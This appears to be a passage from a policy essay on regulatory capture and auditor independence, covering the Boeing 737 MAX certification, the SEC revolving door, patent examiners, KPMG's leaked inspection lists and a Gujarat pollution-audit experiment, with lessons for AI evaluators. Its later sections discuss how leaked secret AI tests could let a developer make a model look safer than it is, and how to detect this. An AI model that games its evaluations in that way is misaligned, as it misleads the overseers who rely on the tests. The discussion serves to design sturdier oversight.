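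The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General reported in February 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

### Warnings that stayed inside Boeing

In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing cited the test in an internal document that it updated six times between 2015 and 2018. Four of the Boeing employees who certified aircraft on the FAA's behalf knew about the result. The House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, though no rule specifically required them to.

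Other unit members did raise concerns with colleagues. In 2015 one asked whether a single faulty sensor could make MCAS fail. In 2016 another questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS kept activating. Boeing made small adjustments but concluded that the design met all requirements, and the FAA did not hear about the concern. Both problems contributed to the crashes. Unit members had the expertise to spot these problems, but they took their questions to people who had a schedule to meet and accepted the answers they got.

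Another case was less dangerous but harder to excuse. The approved MAX design required an alert to warn pilots when sensor readings conflicted. In 2017 a unit member knew that the alert did not work on most MAX aircraft but did not report it. Boeing kept delivering the aircraft without telling airlines or the FAA.

### Did Boeing capture the FAA?

Both Democrats and Republicans criticized the FAA's relationship with Boeing. The House report, written by Democratic staff, attributed the FAA's weak oversight to regulatory capture. Republicans on the committee called the report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The inspector general was more restrained. He found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the process handled new technology in old designs badly and the structure of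 Boeing's unit did not ensure that its members were independent enough. Senate Commerce Committee staff under a Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, reported that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

The House committee describes two cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing, one over the MAX's rudder cables and the other over lightning protection on the 787. A manager can have good reasons to overrule an engineer, but these cases are better evidence of capture than the handling of MCAS, because we know what the agency's specialists would have decided without the managers' intervention. The FAA's engineers did not know enough about MCAS to object to it.

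In a survey that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the FAA service that approves aircraft said outside pressure, such as from industry, interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the 7,147 people in the FAA's wider safety organisation responded, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

### The 2016 survey on undue pressure

In November 2016, as work to approve the MAX neared its end, Boeing surveyed its unit members about pressure from managers. Of the more than 520 who took part, 39% said they had experienced what they saw as potential undue pressure, and 80% of that group had experienced it more than once. About 29% of all respondents worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee.

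Respondents blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and their dual role as company experts and FAA representatives. Whistleblowers told the Senate Commerce Committee about an extreme case of the conflict between these two roles, in which a man had to test engines for the FAA while preparing General Electric's engines to pass those tests.

The figures are high, but they measure the pressure people felt, not how many approvals changed as a result. Business Insider (2019) reported that more than 80% of respondents said they were confident they could address concerns about pressure. Bloomberg noted that the survey covered several types of airliner, so it cannot show how bad the pressure was on the MAX team. If the unit had about 1,500 members at the time, roughly a third responded, and the rest may have felt more or less pressure.

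The FAA later proposed $1.25 million in penalties over alleged undue pressure and interference at Boeing's 787 plant in South Carolina (Werfelman, 2020, *FAA Says Boeing Pressured Agency Designees*).

### The 2020 reform law

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires the FAA to approve new unit members at aircraft manufacturers. Boeing had previously made these appointments largely on its own. The law also bans a manufacturer's supervisors from interfering with unit members' work for the FAA and protects the members' right to speak directly to agency staff. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including how any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command could fail. Without this requirement, Boeing's staff had been able to keep the 2012 simulator result to themselves.

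The law did not make unit members government employees. Boeing still pays them, and their prospects for promotion still depend largely on the company.

### What changed after the law

In August 2021, before the FAA began approving new members of the unit, the head of its Boeing office wrote to the company about interviews with people in the unit. He said the way Boeing appointed and managed them gave "ample opportunity for interference rather than independence" (Stars and Stripes, 2021). One member described having to explain to a manager why they could not approve something. According to CBS News' *FAA investigates safety culture at Boeing after complaints from engineers raise concern*, that member indicated that the company then looked for another member who would.

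Boeing's surveys suggest that conditions then improved. In 2019, 44% of unit members reported undue pressure and 37% worried about retaliation. In a 2022 survey, 49% said interference had eased, 45% saw no change and 6% thought it was worse, according to The Spokesman-Review. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* reported that 24.1% of respondents still had some concern about retaliation. Boeing commissioned the survey, and its earlier ones may have worded the questions differently. The drop in fear of retaliation is encouraging, but the law may not have caused it, because Boeing was also reorganising the unit and dealing with the aftermath of two crashes.

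The law also set up an expert panel, whose report the FAA published in February 2024. Its members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, drew on seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews. Unit members and others told them they doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect people who spoke up. At a Senate hearing that April, Senator Maria Cantwell said that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunity for retaliation but that interference was still happening, according to a text from her office. The panel made 53 recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing and only seven were for the FAA alone. The FAA accepted all 53 in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

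In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel and put it back without the four bolts needed to secure it. The board blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers, and said the FAA's inspections and audits had failed to deal with repeated problems of the same kind. This was mainly a failure of manufacturing and record-keeping, so it provides little evidence about whether unit members could judge designs independently, but it does show that the FAA was still missing problems at Boeing after the reforms.

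The FAA has kept delegating certification work to Boeing, and in May 2025 it renewed the company's authorisation for three years. That September it proposed a $3.1 million fine, partly over an allegation that a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to sign off an aircraft that did not meet standards so that Boeing could deliver it on time. That month it also announced that Boeing could again issue the final safety certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, in alternating weeks with the FAA. The agency said this would give its inspectors more time to watch production.

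### Was delegation itself the problem?

Flying became much safer while the FAA was delegating certification work to manufacturers. The FAA calculated in 2018 that deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation had fallen by 95% over the previous 20 years. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death. These figures would be hard to explain if letting manufacturers check their own aircraft were reliably dangerous.

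They are weaker evidence for the ODA programme than for delegation in general. Most airliners flying in those years had won approval before the programme was fully in place, and safety also depends on pilots, maintenance and air traffic control. The House committee pointed out that regulators had grounded the 787 and the MAX, both of which Boeing developed under the programme. But two aircraft are too few to judge the programme by. In the 787's case, the FAA's own review had missed the weakness in Boeing's analysis of battery fires. The committee looked only at Boeing, so it could not compare the company with other manufacturers that had the same powers.

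Ordinary delegation depends on the regulator knowing which items are risky. The FAA did not know this about the MAX because Boeing had played down MCAS and withheld the worst test result. Boeing was also under strong pressure to finish quickly because it was competing with a new Airbus model, and managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room. The FAA had few experienced engineers. With more of them, it might have asked better questions anyway, but more staff alone would not have been enough, since even a strong team needs to be told that a system has changed.

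### What this means for evaluators inside AI companies

The MAX case is relevant to AI evaluators who work inside a developer. It is also relevant to proposals for an AI agency modelled on the FAA, such as the one made by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Such an agency would face the same shortage of experts as the FAA and would be tempted to solve it in the same way, by having developers' employees do the certifying.

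Pay is a concern, but it can't be the whole explanation, because many of the engineers whom the FAA appointed under the older system were also on a manufacturer's payroll. The newer system changed who chose the engineers and whom they dealt with. One engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that under the old one they knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. This is one person's recollection, and the FAA rarely used its power to remove people; one removal took more than three years. Still, a tester may find it easier to refuse an employer if somebody outside the company can also end their career.

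An AI company that hosts an outside evaluator should therefore not be able to choose the evaluator on its own, or remove them without giving reasons to an outside body. If the evaluator refuses an approval, the company also should not be able to seek it from a more agreeable colleague. A simple rule could prevent that by requiring the company to send the first evaluator's objection to the outside body along with any later approval.

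Reporting lines may matter most, since Boeing's unit members had noticed two of the faults that later proved fatal. A right to contact the regulator helps, but an employee who uses it has to decide to go over a manager's head. A duty to report every serious safety concern to the regulator, including those the company believes it has resolved, removes that decision and makes it harder for a manager to take offence. But a small agency could receive more minor reports than it can handle, which is part of the reason the FAA put Boeing's managers between the unit and the FAA's own experts. The agency's staff would have to sort the reports themselves and know enough about the technology to recognise the important ones.

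## The SEC and staff who leave for the firms they policed

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) employs its own lawyers, accountants and examiners, whereas Boeing itself employed the people who checked its aircraft for the government. But many SEC staff later work for companies the agency regulates or for the law firms that defend those companies. Economists have used court dockets, payroll records and CVs to study whether the prospect of such a job changes how regulators behave while they are still in government.

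The SEC's funding is unlikely to explain what those studies found. Congress decides each year how much the agency may spend, and under a 2010 law the SEC sets its small fee on share sales to raise about that amount. The agency therefore doesn't gain or lose money when a lawyer is lenient or harsh with a company. Industry can still lobby Congress to cut the SEC's budget, but a cut would affect the whole agency, so it can't explain why some lawyers are tougher than others.

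### Where SEC staff go

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had trouble finding out where former SEC staff worked. Until December 2010, most of the SEC did not ask departing employees to name their next employer. GAO's *Securities And Exchange Commission* (2011) reports that 2,127 people left the SEC in fiscal years 2006 to 2010, about 37% of them from occupations relevant to examinations and investigations, such as law and accounting. The SEC had 3,729 permanent employees in June 2011.

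Former staff who want to represent a client before the SEC within two years of leaving must ask for its approval. GAO counted 825 approved requests over five years, from 224 people at 136 organisations. Sixteen organisations, mostly law and consulting firms, employed about 35% of those people. GAO also searched online for 150 former staff and traced 64, of whom 22 had gone to law firms, 15 to consulting firms and 13 to financial firms. People in such jobs often have public profiles, so they may have been easier to trace than other former staff.

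The watchdog group POGO found that 419 former SEC employees filed 1,949 statements from 2001 to 2010 saying they intended to represent someone before the agency, according to InvestmentNews' *'Revolving door' has SEC going in circles* (2013). POGO's *Dangerous Liaisons* (2013) points out that these figures understate how often former employees help clients deal with the SEC, because the duty to file ends after two years. The figures also leave out anyone who advised a client without contacting the agency.

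More recent research shows that the SEC exchanges staff mainly with the corporate side. A ProMarket article reported that none of the enforcement lawyers its author identified at the SEC in 2015 had left for traditional plaintiffs' work, suing companies on behalf of shareholders. *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, from the McCombs School of Business, reported that 76% of the accountants who review companies' filings for the SEC had ties to one of the Big Four accounting firms, which audit most large companies.

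### Were the lawyers who left softer on defendants?

In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2014, final version 2015), deHaan, Koh and colleagues tested whether the hope of a law-firm job had made 336 SEC trial lawyers more lenient or stricter. The lawyers had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. When data collection ended, 58% were still at the SEC, 31% had left for private law firms and 11% had gone elsewhere.

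The researchers could not judge the lawyers by how many cases they won, because 93% of cases ended in a settlement. Instead, they judged toughness by how much money the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the civil case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive. Charging a chief executive is a sign of toughness because it antagonises an influential person who is likely to fight back.

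Lawyers who left for law firms were much like their colleagues on these measures, though they collected more in cases where the SEC won any money. Those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC had been tougher on all three measures. When firms were ranked by how often they did this work, joining one three-quarters of the way up rather than one in the middle was associated with 28% more money collected, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive, though the last result was only marginally significant.

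The result partly reversed in Washington, where SEC lawyers have the best access to senior officials and the most outside job offers. Among lawyers who later joined specialist defence firms, those based in Washington were less likely than those based elsewhere to have brought cases with criminal proceedings. The SEC also collected less money when the law firms on the other side employed more of its former lawyers. Each effect appeared in only one of the three measures, and the researchers tested several subgroups, so one or both could be due to chance.

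A more serious problem is that the study covers only cases in which the SEC filed charges. A lawyer who wanted to please defence law firms could have argued against bringing a case, and the SEC does not publish details of investigations it drops. deHaan and colleagues tried to get around this by looking at scandals with heavy press coverage, where the SEC had little choice but to act. They found no sign of leniency in those cases, but the test is indirect.

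Talent could also explain the main result, since good lawyers win more and get better job offers. The researchers controlled for experience and a degree from a leading law school, which are rough measures of ability. They argue that whether talent explains the result may not matter for policy, because the lawyers who left were tough either way. But it matters for predicting the effect of a hiring ban. If talent made the lawyers tough, a ban would not make the ones who stayed any softer, though it might put off talented applicants.

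These findings concern ordinary trial lawyers, but Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, see a greater risk in the SEC's leaders. However, Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang (2025), in *Navigating the Revolving Door*, traced the careers of senior federal regulators and found that those who had moved between government and industry enforced rules more strictly than those who had not. The regulators who had moved also handled more complex regulations, so the difference may partly reflect their jobs.

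### Patent examiners and the firms that hired them

The strongest evidence of leniency comes from the US patent office. Its examiners decide whether inventions deserve patents, and many leave to join the law firms that file applications for inventors. Pay is a large part of the attraction, since an examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent lawyer can start at as much as $160,000.

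Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture*, linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the examiners' later employers. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialist group, so examiners could not pick easy ones from firms they liked. The economists could also compare how the same examiner treated different firms, and how different examiners treated the same firm.

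Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them, a difference of about 8 to 12 percentage points. They also granted 6% to 11% more patents to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer. This suggests that they were trying to please firms that might hire them, including ones that never did. The patents they granted to future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which is a sign that the inventions were less important.

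The main objection to this conclusion is that examiners may have approved a firm's applications and later joined it for the same reason, such as liking its work. Two of Tabakovic and Wollmann's findings are good evidence against this. The effect was larger in years when firms were hiring many examiners, and there is no obvious reason for examiners' tastes to follow the job market. Examiners who later left the patent office also favoured firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working, while examiners who stayed did not.

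The bias was large where it occurred, but it affected few decisions. Examiners who later became patent lawyers or agents handled only 7% of the applications, and most of those came from firms that did not go on to hire the examiner.

### Credit analysts and bank supervisors

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and their analysts sometimes move to companies they have rated. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) found that these analysts rated their future employers higher than other agencies did, by about 10% of a standard deviation, which Tabakovic and Wollmann describe as modest. Other agencies' ratings are a good benchmark, but a departing analyst might have known something favourable about the company that other agencies didn't. An analyst who thinks a company has good prospects also has a legitimate reason to want to work there.

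Kempf (2020) compared different analysts' ratings of the same securities and found a bias of roughly the same size among analysts who moved to investment banks. But these analysts were also more accurate overall. The hope of a job may have encouraged them to do good work in general and to favour their future employer in the few cases that involved it. Or banks may have hired the best analysts, in which case the job prospects did not cause the accuracy.

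Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) used CVs to follow people moving between banks and the agencies that supervise them. More supervisors left for private jobs when and where enforcement was intense. This fits the idea that strict supervision teaches skills that banks will pay for, and is hard to reconcile with supervisors simply trading leniency for jobs. The study compares states and periods, so it doesn't measure how much tougher any individual supervisor became. New rules or bank failures could increase both enforcement and the demand for people who understand it, even if no supervisor behaved differently.

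### When does a future job make regulators tougher?

These findings conflict less than they appear to. The SEC lawyers in deHaan and colleagues' sample never joined a law firm they had litigated against. Being hard on a defendant did not hurt their chances with the firm that later hired them, and it may have helped, because a firm that defends companies against the SEC gets more business when the SEC is aggressive. The patent examiners and credit analysts, by contrast, were judging the work or finances of their future employers, which gained directly from a favourable decision.

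It also matters who can recognise good work. Opposing lawyers see how an SEC trial lawyer handles a case, and other firms can follow it in the court record. A patent examiner's name appears on letters to the applicant's law firm, but few other people will notice an undeserved patent, and supervisors often approve junior examiners' decisions with little scrutiny. A generous examiner therefore gets credit from the firm and little blame from anyone else. Credit ratings are public, and investors eventually learn which borrowers defaulted. This may be why the bias among analysts was small.

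There are so few AI developers that testers are quite likely to want to work for the company whose model they are testing, whereas an SEC lawyer has dozens of law firms to choose from. An AI institute has less control over this than over whether careful work earns testers a reputation outside the company under test. It can help them earn one by publishing its methods and letting other evaluators repeat its tests. Putting testers' names on reports would not be enough, since patent examiners' names are on their decisions too.

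### Former employers and former colleagues

People who join a regulator from industry could also be biased towards their old firms. deHaan and colleagues found no difference between SEC lawyers who had come from law firms and those who had not, but they had career histories for only 195 pairings of a lawyer and a case.

A larger study of SEC accountants did find a difference. *Conflicted Regulators* (Kubic, Toynbee and Silva, 2024) covers the work histories of more than 250 accountants and over 19,000 reviews of company accounts. It concentrates on accounts that companies later had to correct, where there had been an error to find. Review teams were about 30% less likely to catch the error if a member had worked for the accounting firm that audited the company. These teams asked fewer questions about the parts of the accounts that turned out to be wrong, and when they did ask, they were less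 likely to get the company to correct them.

The McCombs School of Business reports detection rates of 16% to 19% for teams with a connected member and 32% for other teams. The rate for connected teams is therefore 40% to 50% lower, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Managers did not assign reviews at random, so connected accountants may have received companies with subtler errors. The effect was strongest in an accountant's first three to five years at the SEC and then faded, which fits old ties gradually weakening. Toynbee suspects the bias is unconscious.

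The SEC seems to have kept new accountants away from their old firms' clients, but only briefly. An accountant had a 3% chance of reviewing such a company in the first year and a 25% chance in the second. If the bias lasts three years or more, a one-year recusal is too short. A longer recusal would not necessarily put off many recruits, because it limits which cases they work on, not where they can work afterwards. But it requires enough other staff to take those cases, which could be hard for a small AI institute that has hired mainly from two or three labs.

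An AI institute could copy this study's design quite cheaply. It could plant known weaknesses in a test model, give the model to testers with and without ties to the company that supposedly built it, and count how many each group reports. That would avoid the problem of non-random assignments, and the institute would not have to wait years for errors to be discovered.

Former regulators can also influence colleagues who stayed. In *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), Michael Shen and Samuel Tan describe a study of 1,384 lawyers who helped companies answer SEC questions about their filings between 2005 and 2016. Companies that used former SEC lawyers had about 32% lower odds of amending a filing afterwards. The difference came mainly from lawyers who had left the agency recently, which suggests that knowing its current staff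 helped. Shen and Tan matched similar cases, but companies with strong arguments may still have been more willing to pay for a well-connected lawyer.

Some of these moves may benefit the public. Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that financial firms became less risky in the quarter after they hired a former regulator, especially one who had monitored such risks in government. A lab that hires a good tester from an AI institute may likewise build a safer model, even though the institute loses that tester.

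### What cooling-off periods achieve

American federal law mostly lets former officials take new jobs but restricts what they may do in them. They may never represent their new employer to their former agency on a specific matter they worked on personally. For two years, they also may not do so on matters under their official responsibility in their last year in government. For one year, senior staff may not contact their old agency on behalf of anyone seeking official action. As Covington's *Don't Get Stuck in the Revolving Door* (2025) explains, most of the rules cover direct attempts to influence current officials.

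Robert Khuzami, a former head of SEC enforcement, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis and had to wait a year before he could represent the firm's clients in person at the agency. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* notes that he might still be able to advise the firm's lawyers and clients behind the scenes during that year.

Officials nevertheless seem to care about the one-year rule, which applies to staff whose basic pay reaches a threshold ($172,400 in 2021). *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) examined almost 22 million annual pay records from 2004 to 2021 and found unusually many people earning just below the threshold in 33 agencies. It estimated that about half of the staff for whom the threshold mattered had accepted lower pay to stay under it, giving up $6,400 on average. An earlier draft, summarised in Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving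 Door* (2023), also found a cluster below the threshold but put the share at 32% in 13 agencies, so the estimate depends on the method.

The SEC provides a useful check because it was exempt from the rule until 2013, and its staff began to cluster below the threshold only after the exemption ended. The new restriction made outside jobs less attractive to SEC lawyers who earned more than the threshold, and they increased their enforcement activity compared with those who earned less. This suggests that the prospect of outside work had been making them more lenient.

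This seems to contradict deHaan and colleagues, who found that lawyers bound for specialist defence firms were tougher. Both findings could be right if lawyers who want outside jobs take on fewer cases but fight hard in the ones that reach court, where potential employers are watching. The studies also cover different periods. The SEC got a new chair in 2013, and if her priorities affected senior lawyers more than junior ones, Kalmenovitz and colleagues may have attributed some of her influence to the rule.

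Longer cooling-off periods might not do much. *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023) uses a model based on its estimates to predict that doubling the restriction to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5% and the supply of staff by 0.13%. Abolishing it would increase leniency by 1.7% and recruitment by 0.2%. The effects are small partly because staff can avoid the restriction by keeping their pay below the threshold. A rule that covered everyone would prevent this, but it might also deter more recruits.

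The model predicts a much larger effect from better supervision. If lenient regulators were twice as likely to be caught and reprimanded, leniency would fall by half, though the supply of staff would also fall by 4.1%. No agency has tried the policy in this form, but the predictions suggest that an AI institute would gain more from having a second team repeat some of its tests than from adding a year to a cooling-off period.

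There is some direct evidence that restrictions deter recruits. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer new candidates ran for office in American states that adopted revolving-door laws for their legislators. Sitting legislators also became less likely to leave. Politicians have other reasons to seek office, so the effect on technical specialists could be quite different. It might well be larger for AI testers, who can usually earn far more by going straight to a lab.

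Some controls require little money or effort. GAO found that the regional Federal Reserve Banks had a system for comparing bank examiners' past jobs with their current assignments. The SEC had no standards for recording the ethics advice it gave. When one of its associate directors began talking to a high-frequency trading firm about a job, she took appropriate steps to recuse herself from related work, but the SEC's inspector general could not tell from the agency's records which projects she had given up and which she had continued. A written list of those projects would have protected both her and the agency.

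### How KPMG obtained secret inspection lists

Staff who move to industry can also take secrets with them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects firms that audit American listed companies. A levy set under federal law funds the board, so KPMG, one of the Big Four accounting firms, could not threaten its income, but could offer jobs to the board's inspectors.

Each year the board selects some of a firm's audits for inspection and keeps the selection secret until shortly before the inspectors arrive. KPMG had done badly in these inspections. In 2015 it hired a board official who brought confidential documents with him, including a list of the KPMG audits due for inspection that year. A second inspector passed information to the firm while seeking a job there, and then joined it. A third, who also hoped for a job at KPMG, stayed at the board and leaked its inspection plans for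 each of the next two years.

KPMG used the 2016 list to go back over selected audits and improve the files before the inspectors saw them. The scheme ended in 2017 after a partner at the firm reported it. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million SEC penalty for the leak and for separate cheating on training exams.

George Mason University's *Do Former Regulators Improve Quality Audits* (2024) cites research suggesting that hiring inspectors can improve the quality of audits, so the leak does not show that auditors should never hire them. But the board's secret was very valuable to KPMG, and people who wanted to work there could supply it.

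The same thing could happen with undisclosed AI tests. An institute keeps some of its questions and attack methods secret so that a developer can't train a model to handle those particular cases, which would make the model look safer in the test than it was in general use. A former tester could remember enough to help a developer do this without taking any files. The tester might not mean to cheat, since someone who joins a lab's safety team will naturally want to fix the weaknesses they know about. The fixes may be real improvements, but the institute's old test will no longer be a fair sample of the model's behaviour.

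A ban on contacting the institute would not prevent this, since the information goes from the institute to the developer. A ban on joining a developer for several months would help if the institute replaced its secret tests in the meantime. The institute should also cut off a tester's access to undisclosed tests as soon as the tester starts discussing a job with a developer, because two of the people who leaked to KPMG were still working for the board at the time. Keeping some tests that only a few people have seen would make leaks easier to detect. If a model did much better on the widely known tests than on new ones of similar difficulty, the institute would have reason to suspect that the developer had seen the questions.

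## Who chooses and pays the auditor: a pollution experiment and credit ratings

SEC lawyers and patent examiners get their next case from the government whatever they decided in the last one, but private auditors often get their next job from the company they have just audited. Six AI companies, for example, agreed under a White House accord to hire their own outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). In an experiment on factory pollution in India, economists tested what happens when companies can no longer choose and pay their auditors. The history of credit ratings gives less certain evidence on the same question.

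### How factories in Gujarat bought clean reports

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm, whose staff had to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and waste water, and report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. Most of the factories in the later experiment made textiles.

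As safeguards, the rules barred a firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off firms that filed inaccurate reports. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost around 40,000. Auditors and factories told them that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. At those prices, some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

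### The experiment

The economists worked with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They chose 233 at random for a new system, and the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
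- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also re-measured pollution at some of the plants that had hired their own auditors. This let the researchers compare reported pollution with actual pollution under both systems.

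### What happened to the reports and the pollution

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles. They reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of plants. The engineers found only 19% of plants in that range, and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still put 39% of particle readings in the narrow band, compared with 14% in the engineers' measurements.

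Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants the researchers had assigned them to. The result therefore can't be due to better firms joining the new scheme. The same firms reported more honestly when their clients had not chosen them and someone might check their work.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new system. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator's penalties gave the worst polluters the strongest reason to clean up once reports were accurate. Plants at more than ten times the limit received a closure warning or lost their electricity in over 70% of cases, while plants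 just above the limit rarely did.

The pollution result is less certain than the reporting result because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves the estimated reduction, to 0.11 standard deviations, and makes it only marginally statistically significant. Duflo and colleagues had good reason to think the extreme readings were real, because those plants had a record of violations.

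### Which change made auditors more honest?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the changes, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Testing each change separately would have required many more plants. Duflo and colleagues also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. Even if a central fund paid the bill, a plant could still look for a lenient auditor unless auditors were randomly assigned. An auditor could also keep the higher fee and go on inventing numbers if nobody repeated the measurements.

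There is some evidence about two of the changes, pay for accuracy and re-measurement. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. The timing suggests that the bonus mattered, but something else could have changed at the same time. The evidence on re-measurement is more tentative. After engineers began checking some of the plants that hired their own auditors, audit firms reported more accurately at such plants if one of their readings had just been checked. The fear of another check may therefore improve reports even when the client still chooses and pays the auditor.

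Gujarat adopted several of the changes statewide in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the plant nor an official can choose one, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* from J-PAL, a research network to which the four economists belong. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the new guidelines also require somebody to double-check auditors' work. The plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price. The arrangement is based on the assumption that a company's money does little harm if the company can't choose the auditor or bargain over the fee. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because a central fund paid all the assigned auditors.

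### When borrowers began paying for credit ratings

According to the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, investors paid for credit ratings under the system that John Moody established in 1909. In the early 1970s the agencies began charging the issuers instead, the companies and other bodies that borrow by selling bonds. Nobody is sure why, but one theory is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. Issuers want high ratings because they can then borrow more cheaply.

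Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, and its rival Standard and Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average and no longer differed from Moody's.

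The comparison with Moody's rules out a general improvement in the bonds as the cause of the higher ratings. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a good rating, as one would expect if S&P was trying to please customers. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the average rise in ratings reduced an issuer's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, saving $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

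However, comparing two agencies' ratings can't show which agency was right about the borrower. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) offers a more favourable explanation, that issuers share more confidential information with an agency they have hired. It found that ratings from agencies that charged issuers came to predict default better and earlier than ratings from agencies that charged investors, and that their more generous ratings predicted higher profits. S&P may therefore have raised some ratings because it had learned something good about the company. Private information could also have mattered most for the bonds whose issuers had most to gain, so both explanations may be partly right.

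Evidence on long relationships between agencies and issuers points more clearly to leniency. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies with longer relationships had better ratings than otherwise similar companies but did not default less often. Investors seem to have noticed, because they paid less for those companies' bonds. Long-standing clients may have had more influence over the agency or learned how to present themselves well. Forcing companies to change agencies every few years would limit both. But Gujarat already had a three-year limit when its auditors were inventing readings, and a firm that loses one client under such a rule can still use a reputation for leniency to attract others.

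Going back to payment by investors would not necessarily solve the problem. Fazeli (2020) found in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* that Egan-Jones, an agency that charges investors, tended to upgrade bonds that paid higher interest. Regulations make some investors hold more capital against bonds with poor ratings, so an investor who wants the higher interest without the extra capital benefits from a generous rating, just as the issuer does.

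A similar problem could arise with AI if a government agency could buy only models that had passed an audit. The agency's staff might want the best available model as much as the developer wanted the sale. In that case, neither would be keen on a strict evaluator, and having the buyer pay for the audit would not help much.

### What the 2008 crisis adds

Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave top grades to many securities built from risky mortgages, and those securities then lost much of their value. Coffee (2010) argued that conflicts of interest in the rating business could not be removed bit by bit, and presented having subscribers pay for ratings as one of the basic alternatives.

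The crisis showed that inflated ratings can do enormous damage, but it is weaker evidence that payment by issuers caused the inflation. Issuers had been paying for more than thirty years by then without a failure on that scale. The securities were also new and complicated, and an agency that honestly underestimated how many homeowners would default together would have made the same mistake. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that partly addresses this problem by looking inside one agency. Staff who monitored existing securities judged them more accurately than the more commercially minded staff who produced the ratings, and the gap between the two groups' judgments predicted later downgrades. Some people at the agency could therefore have produced better ratings than the ones it sold.

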